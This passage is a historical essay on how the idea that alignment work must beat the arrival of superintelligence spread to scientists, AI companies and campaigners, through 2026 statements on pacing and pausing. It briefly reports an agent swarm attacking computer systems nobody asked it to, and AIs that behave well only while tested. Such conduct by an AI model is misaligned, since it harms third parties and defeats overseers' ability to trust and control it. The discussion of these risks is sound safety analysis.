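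## How did the framing reach scientists, companies and campaigners?

The idea reached scientists and AI companies mainly through people who had dealt with the Singularity Institute or with Bostrom, some of whom have described the contact. The spread of the wording is harder to trace. By 2026, company directors, campaigners and state legislators were saying that safety work had to get ahead of AI. Hardly any asked for a finished theory, and many wanted to postpone the deadline instead of beating it.

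A link between two people's ideas is documented if someone involved has described it or a text names its source. It is plausible if the two were in contact but nobody recorded what they told each other. Similar wording alone is only a resemblance, because it doesn't prove that one person got the idea from the other.

### People and money

According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom discovered the Extropians' discussion group in 1996, while he was studying in London, and became an active participant.

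Shane Legg also had documented contact with Yudkowsky, with whom he argued publicly in 2008 about whether to work out Friendliness first. The Institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research. In 2011, after he had co-founded DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". But he has said he formed his forecast of when AGI would arrive after reading Ray Kurzweil around 2001. The Institute plausibly strengthened his sense of the danger, but he had already rejected its plan.

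DeepMind found an important investor through the Institute. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel at an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and secured his backing. Journalists have reported that Yudkowsky introduced them. In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky on Twitter with helping DeepMind get funded and with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, because he also said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. These accounts support Wei Dai's complaint that the Institute attracted competitors, but they don't show that those competitors accepted the theory-first requirement, since Hassabis wanted Thiel's money to build AGI.

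The best evidence that the idea itself passed from one person to another comes from Jaan Tallinn. In a May 2011 phone call, published in paraphrase as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said the Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem of Friendly AI. He thought pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution, and admitted he knew little about its research. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". This made him feel like a person with a terminal disease, who will look for a cure even if it is the wrong time to look. He was also worried about the deadline, because he thought nobody could correct or reverse a sudden takeoff.

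Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that spread the idea: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. His investment fund also bought about 1% of DeepMind.

Dario Amodei was on the same call and was not convinced. Tallinn had compared work on Friendly AI to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look very different from what people expected, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were probably too vague to apply to what actually happened. Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden of proof was on anyone who said the Institute's work could not be useful. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not answer Amodei's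 question of whether anybody knew enough to reduce it. The call is evidence of both his contact with the Institute and his early disagreement with it.

### The scientists' article and the open letter

In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in the British newspaper The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in history, but that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?*, 2014).

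The four scientists asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation that planned to arrive in a few decades. In the passage, which Wei reproduced in *We should take Skynet seriously*, humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. The comparison includes a deadline but is vague about the preparation. The scientists wanted "all of us" to ask what we could do to improve the chances of a good result, and they did not say that anyone had to finish a theory or wait before building AI.

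Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem apart from four small non-profits: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Tallinn's two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the sentence on its website. It is plausible that the scientists learned part of the argument from these groups.

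Hawking and his co-authors published their article two months before *Superintelligence* came out, so they did not get the framing from the published book, although Khatchadourian wrote that Hawking had echoed its warning. The book did reach Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who both recommended it publicly.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Thousands of people signed it, including Hassabis and Legg. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote a longer list of research questions to accompany it. The influence of Bostrom and MIRI is documented, since the list cites Bostrom's book and MIRI's work on AIs that accept correction. But the signatories called the research "important and timely" without naming anything that had to be finished before building AGI. They mentioned philosophy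 only as one useful subject, along with economics, law, computer security and several branches of AI.

The broader wording allowed people building AI to sign, and it also attracted money. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and MIRI received one of the first grants. Burden says the attention to Bostrom's book and the success of neural networks rallied researchers and funders. Before 2014, work on the dangers of advanced AI was largely theoretical. Afterwards, researchers did more and more experiments because they had a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

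Tegmark also popularised a different way of describing the deadline. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he wrote of a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The Future of Life Institute used nearly the same words as a slogan. This race has no end, because wisdom has to stay ahead for as long as technology keeps improving. That is closer to Wiener's wish in 1960 for understanding to keep pace with machines than to Yudkowsky's demand for a theory.

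The comparison of technology with wisdom is also much older than the Institute. Isaac Asimov complained in 1988 that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people were about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be ready for it (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He sounded like Tegmark, but the resemblance is the only link.

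### Companies choose their own dates

OpenAI set the most exact target. On 5 July 2023, Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced a new team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so the team had to finish by July 2027 to be reasonably sure of being ready in time.

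This is very close to the theory-first requirement, T < B. But Sutskever and Leike called superintelligence alignment fundamentally a machine learning problem, and they were not looking for the kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted. They planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, test it partly by training deliberately misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment, and then have many copies do most of the alignment work. OpenAI also did not promise to delay superintelligence if the team was late.

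The programme had a four-year target but lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015, so Bostrom's influence on OpenAI's leadership is documented. Bostrom plausibly influenced the four-year target too, but there is no comparable documentation for that.

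In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between the intelligence of AI models and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would show whether a model was inclined to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, so the scan might be ready just in time or about a year too late.

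He did not think people could halt AI, writing that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He did want to keep advanced chips from China, reasoning that if democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, they could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He therefore already favored a short delay, but only within that lead. His wording resembles the Institute's, and he had known its argument since at least 2011. But he wanted a tool to detect bad goals, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a theory that would let builders specify good ones.

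### Campaigners ask for a prohibition

Yudkowsky went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argued that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" or the present understanding of AI would kill everyone. They did not rule out building one safely with a much better understanding. This is still the theory-first requirement of the *Superintelligence* era, and they still believed people would have only one chance to get it right. But, in line with MIRI's new strategy, they wanted governments to stop everyone from trying to build one.

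Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), worked out how such a halt might operate. They work at MIRI and cite the book, so the influence is documented. They propose three main limits:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Anyone who uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
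- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

Scher and colleagues proposed limits that would make it illegal to train another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. They also wanted to restrict research on better algorithms, because better algorithms would let people build stronger AIs within the limits.

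They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They thought solving alignment might take decades, so the agreement would have to cover every country. They acknowledged that this would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and could create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they considered racing more dangerous.

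In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. Tallinn is a documented link between the Singularity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, but he was one of several founders and it is unclear who first thought of these conditions.

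A small group could finish a theory on its own, as Yudkowsky once hoped to do, but a scientific consensus requires other researchers to examine the theory and accept it. Their review partly answers Wei Dai's objection that a small team can never be sure it has found every mistake. But scientists might agree and still be wrong, and nobody can test a superintelligence before it is built. Even a correct and widely accepted theory would not be enough if the public still opposed building a superintelligence.

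### Brakes, a pause at human level, and "pacing"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement saying that their companies might be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately. The first version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

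The signatories wanted a way to slow down to be ready by the time AI research became automated. This adds another deadline, because people can postpone B only if they have a way to do so before B arrives. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say how much safety work had to be complete before AI research was automated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many builders think they may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing it alone.

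Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects comments from people who signed the letter. One at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This is nearly the same as the Institute's 2010 warning about weak AIs that behave well on purpose. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. This evidence shows only a resemblance in both cases, though a link is plausible because Yudkowsky's writing was so well known among alignment researchers.

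The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, in Axios' *First look*, that a delay would give people more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence presents. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It is a story about what would happen if the American government made only good decisions, and goes roughly like this:

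1. The United States and China agree to locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect.
2. They let companies train stronger AIs, and raise the permitted level of ability together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the cleverest people. Guards and other AIs watch these systems, which do not have to be fully trustworthy.
4. Billions of copies work on alignment, and people use the results to make the AIs more trustworthy.
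5. Once people are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons.

People would not have to proceed to superintelligence in 2040. Alexander wrote that if the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of solving everything, people should give them that time. He was much more worried about delay before 2040. An AI agreement might collapse, as the Iran nuclear agreement did after barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimated that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so China might secretly keep the other 1.5% and use them to build a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Better algorithms would also let people train dangerous AIs with fewer chips.

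Let E be the day when the agreement stops working. Even if the agreement holds B back until then, the plan still requires T < E, so the agreement postpones the deadline without removing it. Suppose, with invented dates, that an agreement begins in 2030 and stops working in 2045. If the remaining alignment research takes ten years from 2030, it finishes five years before the agreement fails, but if it takes 20 years, it finishes five years too late.

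This proposal gives philosophy a larger role than the other recent ones do. While the AIs work on alignment, people would debate whether AIs should obey governments, follow humanity's general will or look for moral truth. Alexander expected superintelligences to solve any remaining solvable philosophical problems, which resembles Bostrom's advice to leave the eternal questions to more capable minds. The link with Yudkowsky is documented, because Alexander refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the case against going too fast.

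In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. The essay links to the employees' statement, which he had signed in July. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

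Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. That delay is enough if alignment is nearly within reach. If T is four years away and B is three, postponing B by two years means the theory arrives first. If T is twenty years away, as Scher and colleagues would readily believe, the same two years make little difference. Amodei and MIRI both want more time but disagree greatly about how much work is left.

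Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments should try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

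In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AIs from taking over their own improvement entirely. He also denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Such a rush was roughly the Singularity Institute's plan for more than a decade, although he did not say he had the Institute in mind. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that careful companies could make the risks very small.

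### What changed in the wording

| Text | What people must finish | Before what | Who must finish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | The core technical work on aligning superintelligence | Superintelligence, possibly before 2030 | A team at OpenAI |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Tools that reliably find most faults in a model | A "country of geniuses", possibly by 2026 or 2027 | Mainly AI companies, with help from other scientists |
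| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | A far better understanding of AI | Anyone builds superintelligence | Researchers, while governments hold everyone back |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Governments lift a prohibition | Scientists and the public |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development | AI research speeds up beyond human control | Governments, with support from the United States |
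| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Alignment that people can trust | Superintelligence, around 2040 or later | AIs under American and Chinese supervision |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Enough alignment work and safeguards for the next models | Models reach critical levels of ability | AI companies, with outside evaluators checking |

Only Yudkowsky and Soares still ask for anything much like a theory of how to build a safe mind. The others mostly want techniques that work, evidence that they work, or agreement among the people who judge the evidence. One reason is that researchers now have powerful models to study. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time could not yet deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria, and called today's models an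 "almost endless gold mine of insight".

In this respect Amodei is closer to Goertzel and Karnofsky, who wanted to learn from experiments, than to Yudkowsky. Amodei's doubts in 2011 were of the same kind. He now accepts a deadline, but thinks that people can do much of the necessary work only shortly before it.

Some people no longer expect anyone to finish solving alignment. An OpenAI employee who signed the July statement wrote that alignment needs continual investment and isn't something people solve once. In September a group writing on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to agree on a common pace until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable AI. Like Tegmark, the group was comparing two speeds, but a field can move faster than AI for a year and still be far behind.

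People also became more interested in moving the deadline because training powerful AIs turned out to require many specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a treaty, because only a few factories make the chips and companies need thousands of them for the most advanced models. This is a good reason to reconsider the Institute's 2010 pessimism about treaties, but verification may become harder if people learn to train dangerous AIs with far fewer chips.

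### Does the softer wording hide the danger?

Soares called the July statement decent by the standards of 2024, but thought the employees made the danger sound much smaller than many of them believed it was. They began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and announce that better commutes are not guaranteed. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" let the public imagine agents that break into computer systems, while the signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. He did not see how the proposed security measures and oversight would control a superintelligence that could improve itself.

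Mowshowitz agreed that the employees had played down the danger, and would have preferred a stronger first sentence. But he thought they were right to be vague. People with very different views of the risk could sign, because they only had to agree that governments should prepare a way to slow AI down. If governments waited for everyone to agree about the danger, they might have no way to slow AI down when they needed to.

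Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and it is hard to imagine them endorsing one that put the chance of destroying civilisation at 90%. But Soares has identified a practical problem as well as one of tone. If governments think they are buying time to deal with hacking, they may let development speed up again once companies have fixed their security, even if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.
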